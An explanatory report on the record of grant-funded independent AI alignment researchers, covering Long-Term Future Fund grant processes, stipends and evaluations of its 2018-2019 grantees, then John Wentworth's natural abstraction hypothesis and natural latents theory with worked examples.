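# The track record of grant-funded independent alignment researchers

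## What a grant-funded independent researcher is, and how the grants work

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but the system may still behave differently afterwards. Some alignment researchers study the mathematics of goals and agency, others train and test models, and others work on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Most alignment researchers are employees of AI companies, universities or nonprofit institutes.

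Since about 2018, a smaller group has done the same work on philanthropic grants, outside any such institution. Their best-known funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 to August 2026. It was one of the EA Funds, which pool donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Most of the LTFF's managers worked part-time, partly by design. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do.

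Many independent researchers publish first on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a community discussion site where readers comment and vote on posts. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical alignment work, and its members are researchers at established organisations and their collaborators. It officially launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. An introduction on the Alignment Forum, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, directs people without such connections to LessWrong, where they can contribute and get feedback. No journal or conference reviews a post on either site before it appears.

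### Who counts as independent

In this report, an independent researcher is someone who receives a grant personally and has no employer or supervisor setting their research agenda. Unpaid hobbyists who post on LessWrong also choose their own research, but they have no grant, so their results, however good, are not evidence of what grants achieve.

PhD students are harder to classify. *April 2023*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists many of them, from a student who received $3,950 to start a doctoral project to an anonymous one who received $63,259 for a PhD on the interpretability of neural networks. When the LTFF took questions from the public in December 2020, one participant argued that a student doing alignment work in an ordinary PhD programme is "sorta an independent researcher" (Long-Term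 Future Fund, 2020). This is partly right, since a supervisor from another field is unlikely to set an alignment agenda. But the university still provides training, colleagues and often a salary, and only a small part of the result can be credited to a grant of a few thousand dollars.

Graduates of MATS, a training programme first called SERI MATS, are similarly hard to classify. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under one or more mentors. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants were accepted, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. The extension stipend in MATS's 2026 terms is $7,680 a month. In earlier years the LTFF funded some extensions itself, including a $24,000 grant to Matt MacDermott for three months of theoretical work. A fellow on an extension still has a mentor, who usually helped choose the topic. Many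 fellows later won LTFF grants for their own projects, and from then on they count as grant-funded independent researchers.

Small unincorporated teams fit the description of a grant-funded independent researcher fairly well, because nobody in them employs anybody else. For example, Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin shared $125,000 in May 2022 to investigate why neural networks develop separable parts. Some individuals join a virtual institute, such as the Ronin Institute. These institutes can administer a grant and act as an employer on paper, so that the researcher gets health cover, but they let the researcher choose what to research.

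### Why a funder would pay individuals

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) who also runs LessWrong, gave several reasons for funding individuals in the 2020 question session. He said that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many donors disliked giving to individuals, partly because such gifts are often not tax-deductible, and EA Funds had a legal structure that got around this problem. He also thought the intellectual work suited people working alone or in small groups, because the field needed many people exploring many directions.

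Adam Gleave, another manager at the time, was less keen. Gleave thought it hard to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. On this view, the grants mainly supported people until an organisation could hire them. Most alignment organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, so talented people had to wait for jobs, and a grant let them build a portfolio in the meantime. The managers never settled this disagreement, which affects how to judge the record. A grantee who leaves for a job after six months is a success if the grant was meant to support them until they were hired, but something closer to a loss if the aim was a lasting body of independent work.

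### One grant, from application to renewal

Joseph Bloom's February 2023 grant is fairly typical. Bloom asked for money to continue studying decision transformers, neural networks that choose actions by treating a game as a sequence to be continued. The aim was to find circuits, small groups of components inside the network that carry out a particular computation. By then the LTFF accepted applications at any time, rather than in three rounds a year as it had before, and it was funding about 37% of them.

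Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Thomas Larsen assessed Bloom's. Larsen liked Bloom's initial result, which was finding circuits in a small model, and thought interpretability was neglected for systems that learn by trial and error. A referee placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a machine learning course for people entering the field. Larsen also considered what Bloom would do without the grant, which was to look for money elsewhere and, failing that, try for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs because working at an organisation "is generally more productive than independent research". But the jobs were scarce, and if none came through, paying Bloom to work alone seemed a good use of money.

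The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, a grant passed if its average score exceeded the funding bar, which was 2.5 when Bloom applied and 2.9 by that August. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. The ARM Fund, a sister fund, uses the same scoring system. Its *Our grantmaking process* says that other reviewers next check points outside the managers' expertise, chiefly charity law, and that nearly every approved application passes. The grantee then signs the paperwork and receives the money, which in Bloom's case was $50,000 for six months.

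The process was lighter in practice than this outline suggests. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week, and that by default only one manager and the chair looked at each application. The median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, though some waited far longer. A manager answering questions for the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that 5 to 20% of evaluations included explicit numerical estimates of a project's value. For the rest, managers relied on references, past work and their own sense of the research direction.

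Grantees got little feedback after receiving their money. They all had to file a progress report on how they had spent it, but the Long-Term Future Fund admitted, when advertising for a full-time chair, that it never seemed to have time for regular detailed feedback. Managers examined a grantee's work in detail only if the grantee applied again, and they renewed the grant if progress was strong and independent research still looked like the person's best option. The bar for a renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant, because managers would take a chance on an unproven project but would not renew one that was clearly not working. Most grants ended after one term because they paid for a career change or a single project. Some grantees were funded for longer. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund supported Logan Smith for two years at $40,000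 every six months.

### How large a stipend

Habryka's rule of thumb was to set stipends at industry pay minus 30%, a figure applicants could work out for themselves without long negotiation. The rate was meant to be high enough that able people wouldn't simply take industry jobs, but low enough not to attract people who wanted an income with little supervision and no pressure to show results. Habryka also thought self-employed people should get about 20 to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

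The two adjustments nearly cancel. Someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would start from $105,000, and the self-employment supplement would bring that to between $126,000 and $147,000. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, described a simpler procedure in the same 2023 report. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live, and took roughly 70% of it, especially for new and unproven grantees. The fund paid requests close to that figure. For other requests, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more willing to lower a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh defended the amounts by noting that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, while a grant came without an office, benefits or job security.

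The resulting stipends varied widely with location and seniority. In that period, Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of study and research in Buenos Aires, and Gergely Szucs received $70,000 for six months to survey the field and begin contributing to it. By 2023, when money had become scarce, even Habryka was unsure of the rule and thought it plausible that the fund should pay substantially less and accept losing some talent.

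### Hits-based giving

The LTFF could justify paying people with thin track records to work unsupervised because it did not expect most of its grants to succeed. It practised hits-based giving, an approach that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set out in a 2016 essay and still follows. The argument starts from expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 (0.1 × 5,000 = 500). A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore be willing to back a project that is more than 90% likely to fail, provided that success would be large enough. The essay's examples include Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill when others would not. The essay concedes that such stories may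 suffer from survivorship bias, since failed projects are rarely written about.

There are other reasons for caution. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, acknowledges that the funder's estimates probably err on the optimistic side, which in practice favours safer projects. The approach also differs from venture capital, to which its supporters often compare it. An investor in a failed company usually loses only the stake, whereas a bad grant in this field can do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

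Zhang and colleagues write that in its votes, the LTFF leaned towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral, on the theory that such grants become big successes more often than grants that everyone mildly approves of. In one such case, the fund considered giving $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for the field. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, and it passed on a vote even though two other managers who studied it doubted that it met the bar.

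An enthusiastic manager still needed colleagues to think a project at least mildly good. One score of +5 and two of zero average 1.7, below any threshold the fund is known to have used. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.7, which was enough for most of the fund's history. One person's enthusiasm counted for much more when only one manager and the chair read an application.

Hits-based giving also makes a funder hard to fault, because many failed projects are expected. The fair test is whether there were large successes and whether they were worth the cost of the whole portfolio. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Roughly half of the money went out between January 2022 and March 2024. These totals cover everything the fund supported, including biosecurity projects, conferences, a $15,000 grant for a novel and $200,000 for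 a forecasting website, and in 2023 the fund had no good breakdown by cause. Individual alignment researchers received less than the total, so $35 million is the wrong cost to compare with the field's successes.

### How to tell whether a grant worked

The fund's grants are harder to evaluate because, as of 2020, its managers did not formally record in advance what would count as success. Habryka had tried making forecasts for LessWrong and found that a useful set took 5 to 10 hours, which was too long for grants of this size. The evidence therefore has to come from what happened after each grant.

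MATS reports its record using the usual measures, which are publications (more than 215), citations (more than 17,000) and the share of its pre-2026 alumni working in the field (75%). Each measure has a flaw when applied to independent researchers. Paper counts miss work that stayed on a forum, and they can rise without much new research, as when the LTFF paid $40,000 for two researchers to turn finished posts into academic papers. Citation counts favor popular topics, so a theorist in a field of five people will look unproductive beside an average contributor to a crowded one. Hiring shows that an employer valued the researcher, but the employer might have hired them without the grant.

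Some grantees wrote software for other researchers. Its download and user counts show that a tool is convenient, but little about whether the research done with it was good. The remaining option is to rely on experts, who can take all of this into account but often disagree. For example, Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, described interpretability work by the fund's grantees and by the AI company Anthropic as among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field objected strongly that Anthropic's version was much more valuable. Zhang found the objection plausible but was not fully convinced, and admitted lacking the technical expertise to decide.

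## The 2018 and 2019 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund

In its first two rounds, the LTFF gave mostly to established organisations and published little about its reasons. A new team changed this in late 2018. Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka chose the grants of November 2018 (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018, *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions*) and April 2019.

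The November round was small and hurried because the managers wanted to finish before the end-of-year donation season. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants totaling $95,500. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, received $40,000, and Ought, a nonprofit that tries to apply alignment ideas in practice, received $10,000. The rest went to a summer school on AI safety, a forecasting community and a one-day meeting beside a machine learning conference. No individual received money to do alignment research. More than 50 smaller projects had applied, and the managers wanted to give them about $250,000. They ran out of time to check the promising ones, so they left some of their money unspent.

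The next round was nine times as large, mainly because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had opened. The managers recommended 23 grants from almost 100 applications. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which handled legal checks and payments, paid 21 of them, worth $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Private donors paid for the other two. The 21 grants are grouped by purpose below.

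| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (CFAR, MIRI, Ought) | 3 | $250,000 | 29% |
| Forecasting platforms | 3 | $167,000 | 19% |
| Other research and study by individuals | 5 | $150,000 | 17% |
| Events and community building | 5 | $149,150 | 17% |
| Alignment research by individuals | 4 | $120,000 | 14% |
| Videos about alignment | 1 | $39,000 | 4% |

The largest single grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

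The managers tried two ways of choosing grants. At first, each manager scored every application, and they discussed any that had at least one supporter. Some managers felt that this favoured proposals everyone found vaguely good but nobody was excited about. They then let each manager direct 15% of the budget almost freely, subject to a colleague's veto, and propose uses for a further 45%. They added up these proposals until the money ran out. The second method added one grant to the list and removed another, so the change of method made little difference in this round.

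### The alignment proposals and the reasons for funding them

Three of the four alignment grants, each for $30,000, paid for what Zhu called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague concepts precise enough to reason with. Nikhil Kunapuli drew on biology to understand two AI safety problems: how a system can try new actions without causing a disaster, and how it can keep working when conditions change. Kunapuli pointed out in the application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down its ecosystem, even though both have many interdependent parts.

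Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent, given its architecture and training. Zhu's example was the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can represent board patterns and future moves but not a plan to take over the world. David Girardo was looking for the basic elements needed to describe hierarchies of abstractions, using category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience. The fourth grant went to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects.

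Zhu gave almost identical reasons for the three deconfusion grants, saying that the research directions were promising and that talking to each applicant had taught Zhu a lot about AI safety. A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo, and Zhu had previously founded a company with Srinivasan. MIRI researchers were to assess the quality of all three people's work, but Zhu did not describe what a good result would look like, which makes the grants hard for an outsider to judge.

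Habryka wrote at much greater length and said openly when his evidence was weak. He was least confident about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for studying machine learning and AI safety, and accepted less vetting because the sum was small. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 to research AI forecasting and strategy after leaving an organisation in that field. Habryka recommended this grant so that a capable person would have enough money to look for the right role without rushing. He had read a little of McCaslin's work and liked it, but said that was not his reason. Adam Gleave later made a similar case for such grants.

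### Objections from donors and readers

The recommendations drew more than 180 comments on the EA Forum. Many readers praised the detail, while others criticised individual grants. The longest objections concerned a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific thinking, to participants in mathematics olympiads. One commenter saw no evidence that this was better than handing out cheaper books about effective altruism, and doubted that olympiad winners needed help with logic. Habryka replied that he wanted to improve the participants' thinking, not recruit them, and that the organisers had read the book and were keen to give it out. This was one of the two grants that private donors eventually paid for.

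Another dispute mattered more for independent researchers. Habryka had explained that he turned down some good plans because he could not assess the applicant in the time available, and that this probably favoured people the managers already knew. Several commenters thought this unfair to outsiders. One proposed judging applications blind and having two people work full-time for a month on a round of this size.

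Habryka answered that checking an unknown applicant properly took 5 to 10 extra hours, and that without such checks he would expect the average grant to do more harm than good. Doing this for everyone would have added 250 to 500 hours to the work of managers who had other full-time jobs. He had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote about, although he often relied on people he trusted who had. He also disclosed that he lived in the same group house as one grantee.

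A more favourable commenter calculated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, with 73% of the money, went to projects that large funders and ordinary donors would otherwise have missed. This is plausible for most of the individuals, but the commenter assumed it based on the type of recipient. Private donors funded both of the recommendations that CEA did not pay, so at least some of these projects could find money elsewhere.

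When another reader asked how the managers would check on results, Habryka replied that the main check would come at renewal, as it did in later years. The published reasons for grants also became shorter. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka described his explanations as less detailed than before and said he was cutting the time he gave to the fund. He cited the pandemic and his declining enthusiasm about what the fund could add, not the harsh criticism that some commenters had warned in 2019 would discourage detailed reports.

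### Sempere's evaluation

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is an outside evaluation of both rounds, made at least two years after the money went out. Sempere deliberately kept it quick, with a short search of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in each round. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23.

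| Sempere's verdict | Money | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| About as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Less well than hoped | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Failed | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 23 |

If success means doing at least as well as expected, 11 of the 17 grants with enough information to judge succeeded, or 65%. Sempere found very little about another six grants. The success rate across all 23 is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Including the five grants he left out widens the range to 39–79%.

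Measured by money, the lowest figure for the 23 rated grants is 41%, but a single grant may explain why it is below 48%. CFAR's $150,000 grant does not fit into any of the four categories with a verdict. Only the top category totals that much, and $39,000 of it went to the video maker Robert Miles, which leaves $139,500. CFAR's grant must therefore be among the unknown grants or the five that Sempere left out. If it is among the unknown grants, it accounts for more than half of their money, and removing it raises the lowest figure to 50%.

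Sempere summarized the results as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but did not show how he reached that figure. He found it intuitively disappointing, although he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The figure is close to the share of money that went to successful grants, and to the share of judged grants that beat expectations (6 of 17, or 35%). It is too low as an estimate of how many rated grants met expectations, since that share is 48% even if every unknown grant is counted as a failure. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, because when Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with little online presence, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

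Readers disagreed about what the figures implied. One thought the results were so good that the fund must have been too cautious. The ratings cannot be used to resolve this because they don't measure the size of the largest successes, which hits-based giving depends on. The top category includes both a project that slightly beat its target and one that could be worth more than all the others combined.

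These figures have other problems as a record of independent alignment research. One person made all the ratings from public information, and he published only two of them in full because he feared that a mistaken verdict could hurt a grantee. He also did not define "expected" in the evaluation. When a reader asked, he said he had judged each grant by the purpose the managers gave for it, or by something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. By that standard, a workshop that takes place as planned rates as highly as a research project that reaches a difficult goal.

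Most of the grants were not for research. One of the two published examples is a community centre in Moscow, which Sempere rated as successful as expected after its organiser reported that the grant had kept it open until 2020. The sample's total matches what the fund paid in the two rounds only if it includes the $28,000 book giveaway, which a private donor funded. In answer to readers' questions, Sempere said that most individuals pursuing research had done visibly well, and that the rest seemed to have vaguer plans. He admitted that he might have called plans vague because they had failed.

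### Robert Miles's videos

The other published example is Miles, who explains alignment research on YouTube. In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos with the organisation RAISE, but Habryka doubted the value of what RAISE was building. In April 2019 he recommended $39,000 for Miles's own work, with no conditions on whom Miles worked with. Habryka liked that the videos presented alignment as a set of technical problems, and said that Miles often discussed with researchers which concepts needed better explanations. He also credited Miles with inventing the term "corrigibility" for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

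One commenter called the videos unsuccessful. At the time, those on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while Miles's appearances on the larger channel Computerphile often passed 100,000. In the two years after the grant, Miles released nine videos on Miles's own channel that averaged 107,000 views, or about 960,000 in total. Assuming that Miles needed a similar grant every year, Sempere estimated a cost of 7 cents a view. On the same assumption, the grants for the two years would total $78,000, or about 8 cents a view. Miles also received roughly $12,000 a year from supporters, so the views cannot all be credited to the fund, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

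This is good evidence that Miles found a larger audience, but much weaker evidence about his effect on alignment. Sempere thought the value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he had no measure of that. Miles already had skills and an audience before the grant, so some of the growth would probably have happened without it.

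### Experience and the next grants

Sempere noticed that grantees across the sample who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, and Miles fits this pattern. He suggested that people might first pursue a direction unpaid, show that they could do it, and receive money afterwards. He acknowledged that this has drawbacks, and it clearly excludes anyone who cannot afford to work unpaid. His method may have exaggerated the difference, since a quick search is more likely to find the work of someone who already publishes.

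By November 2019, after Sempere's sample ends, the managers were giving a larger share to individuals in alignment. Habryka listed 15 grants worth $471,000, of which $113,000 (24%) went to four people to do alignment research or move into it. All four had some connection to established researchers. Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician who received $43,000, had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher spoke well of the work. Joe Collman received $10,000 to study debate with guidance from the machine learning researcher David Krueger. Debate is a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

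Daniel Demski, who had attended several MIRI summer programmes, received $30,000, partly to finish a joint paper on decision theory. The paper's goal is to show, with fewer assumptions than the standard argument needs, that an agent with preferences among its actions in each possible situation can be described as assigning probabilities to the situations and values to the outcomes.

The same round renewed McCaslin's funding at $40,000. This time Habryka relied on the work itself, including unpublished drafts that compared biological evolution with the training of neural networks. Turner, an alignment grantee from April 2019, went on to prove theorems about power-seeking and develop ways of steering language models.

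The fourth alignment grant of November 2019 was $30,000 for John Wentworth to build a theory of abstraction. Wentworth had been posting ideas frequently on the Alignment Forum, and Habryka said one of the main reasons for the grant was that leading researchers had responded to them in detail.

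## John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions

Wentworth has worked on abstraction since his 2019 grant, so his case is a fair test of what years of grant-funded theory can produce. That grant paid for *Abstraction 2020*, a series of posts about which details of a causal model a reasoner can discard and still make useful predictions. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave him another $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021), four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one gave no score.

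Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, explained the decision. Hubinger found the project exciting, but would have supported it on the strength of Wentworth's earlier posts alone. Hubinger argued that researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas others did not find promising. Hubinger's MIRI colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski also thought highly of the work.

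Wentworth's later funding has been much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by his collaborator, David Lorell. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the S-Process, evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for a project, and software uses their estimates to divide the money. Advances awarded before the round ended covered $200,000 of Wentworth's sum and $130,000 of Lorell's. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, receives the money on their behalf.

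### The hypothesis and its importance for alignment

An abstraction keeps a little of the information about a system and discards the rest. An engineer can predict what a computer chip will do from the voltages at certain points, without following every electron. Often the engineer can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a circuit of logical operations. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds modelling the same world will settle on many of the same abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) divides the hypothesis into two claims that people sometimes treat as one.

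One part of the theory is the universality hypothesis, which holds that many thinking systems learn similar abstractions. One observer of a rotating gear might track its speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the path of a single atom inside it. The hypothesis also requires the set of useful abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that it includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of the two. Finally, any sufficiently general mind should be able to learn an abstraction when it becomes relevant, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from one or two snowfalls.

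The other claim, the redundant information hypothesis, is a mathematical description of what natural abstractions have in common. Wentworth proposes that they depend only on highly redundant information, meaning information that is stored many times over. An observer can work out the gear's speed from any small patch of it, but the velocity of one atom is recorded almost nowhere else. He argues that physical interactions are local and noisy, so most details disappear before they can affect anything far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving.

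The hypothesis matters for alignment because developers cannot aim an AI system at something it has no concept of. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) proposes to understand abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, find a good target among the system's own concepts, and redirect the system's search towards it. In the luckiest case, human values are themselves natural abstractions, and even crude alignment methods might work. If only ordinary concepts such as trees and cars are natural, interpretability still becomes easier. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

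A reader of the 2025 plan objected that the concepts that matter most for alignment may be exceptions to the hypothesis. Love and humour may seem natural to humans because of how human minds are built, and an AI system with a different design might not arrive at them. The reader added that how people's values change as they learn and reflect also depends on that human design. The objection is serious because the hypothesis could be true of gears, gases and trees but not of the concepts developers need as a target for alignment.

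### The 2023 critique

By 2023 Wentworth had published many posts, each adding a small piece to the theory. He stated most of the definitions and proofs informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Jenner and colleagues met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, then wrote out two of the proofs in full and sorted the other claims by how well he had supported them.

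The best established result was the telephone theorem, named after the game in which a message passes down a line of people. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The information that each variable carries about the first cannot increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far down the chain, the remaining information therefore passes almost perfectly from one variable to the next, and it can serve as a summary of the first variable.

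| Claim | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Information that travels far settles into a stable summary (telephone theorem) | Proved |
| If a small summary captures everything that a large, sparsely connected system reveals about its parameters, most of the system follows a simple family of distributions | Proved, apart from some technical conditions |
| The summaries in the telephone theorem depend only on redundant information | Proof sketch |
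| The smallest variable that explains all the links between parts of a system depends only on redundant information | Informal argument |
| The simple family of distributions also describes redundant information | Proof wrong; Wentworth gave an 80% chance that the claim is false |
| Most information in the universe is not redundant | Assumed, with arguments from physics |
| Humans and AI systems learn similar abstractions | Empirical, with mixed evidence |

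The proofs therefore covered only what happens to information in a mathematical model. The theory's claims about human and artificial minds rested on examples and intuition.

The critics also pointed out that the theory described which information an abstraction contains, but not how a mind or a neural network would represent it. They added that its theorems applied in the limit of infinitely long chains or infinitely many variables, whereas real abstractions work in finite systems. Wentworth agreed with both points and said he was working on them. He also conceded that he had been overexcited when he made one of the claims for which the critics found no theoretical support.

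Wentworth and his critics disagreed about whether the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because things interact mostly with what is near them, and that no sensible observer would use a variable that combines five distant patches of space. One critic answered that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which is a reasonable description even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. The problem remains, because the later theory also assumes that two agents divide the world in the same way.

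Wentworth and the critic disagreed most sharply about precision and experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced the project to test the hypothesis, no major test had been done. He replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when he expected to learn from them, not to build an impressive case. He thought academic incentives push people to put making their work defensible ahead of finding the truth, for instance by adding formal detail that does not match reality. The critic agreed that this described some academic work fairly, including his own, but thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster. He also guessed that very few people could use Wentworth's style of argument successfully in the long run.

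### Natural latents

Wentworth's main answer to the complaint about infinite limits was natural latents, which he presented at the end of 2023. A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the fullest account of natural latents and acknowledges support from both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

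Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to explain them. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small number.

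The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated pieces of the gas. Either piece is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, neither piece gives any more information about the other. A complete list of the particles in the first piece also mediates, but it is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second piece.

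The central theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Call the mediating latent Λ and the redundant one Λ′, and suppose for simplicity that Λ′ is either 0 or 1. Someone can work out Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Now fix the value of Λ, and let p be the probability that Λ′ is 1 given that value. Because Λ mediates, the two answers are then independent, so they would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). But they never disagree, so p must be 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

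The same reasoning works when Λ′ can take more than two values. Intuitively, all the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent contains only shared information.

This lets Alice and Bob translate between their concepts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, because his model has to explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected. By the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever concepts Bob uses. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

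Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition for this guarantee to hold. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ explains everything it shares with X₂. The guarantee then requires that X₁ determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

### Approximation, and the example of a coin

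Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so the size of the errors matters. Let ε_med measure how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the observations. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For two observations, the theorem then becomes:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

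Small errors in the conditions therefore lead only to small errors in translation. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so it usually helps to group many small observations into two large ones.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 2,000 times without knowing its bias, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the second 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of X₁, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often in those flips.

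Given the bias, the two halves are exactly independent, so ε_med is 0. Carol can read Λ′ from the first half. She can also guess it from the second, since a coin that favours heads will nearly always give a majority of heads in both halves. The guess is unreliable only when the coin is almost fair. Carol can estimate the bias from a thousand flips to within about 0.03, so the doubtful cases are biases between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. These make up about 6% of the possibilities, and Carol is uncertain by up to one bit in each, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation).

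The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Since Carol reads the majority from the first half without error, a more careful version of the proof halves this to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, because knowing the bias exactly is better than estimating it from another 1,000 flips. The theorem's bound of 0.12 bits is therefore about three times the true figure, but it is still useful.

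The example also shows how much the theorem assumes. Carol's two halves come from the same coin and share one simple hidden cause. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some fact that each reveals, and are otherwise independent. Many pairs of observations share no such fact. The agents must also make the same predictions and agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent must explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Whether human and AI concepts meet these conditions is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

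### Work since 2025 and the missing tests

A weaker, "stochastic" version of natural latents requires only that X₁ contain all the information about the latent that X₁ and X₂ contain together, even if that isn't enough to determine the latent. One reader gave the example of a temperature that affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Neither sign gives the exact temperature, but if both appear at about the same threshold, either one shows which side of the threshold the temperature is on. This simpler fact is a natural latent in the strong sense.

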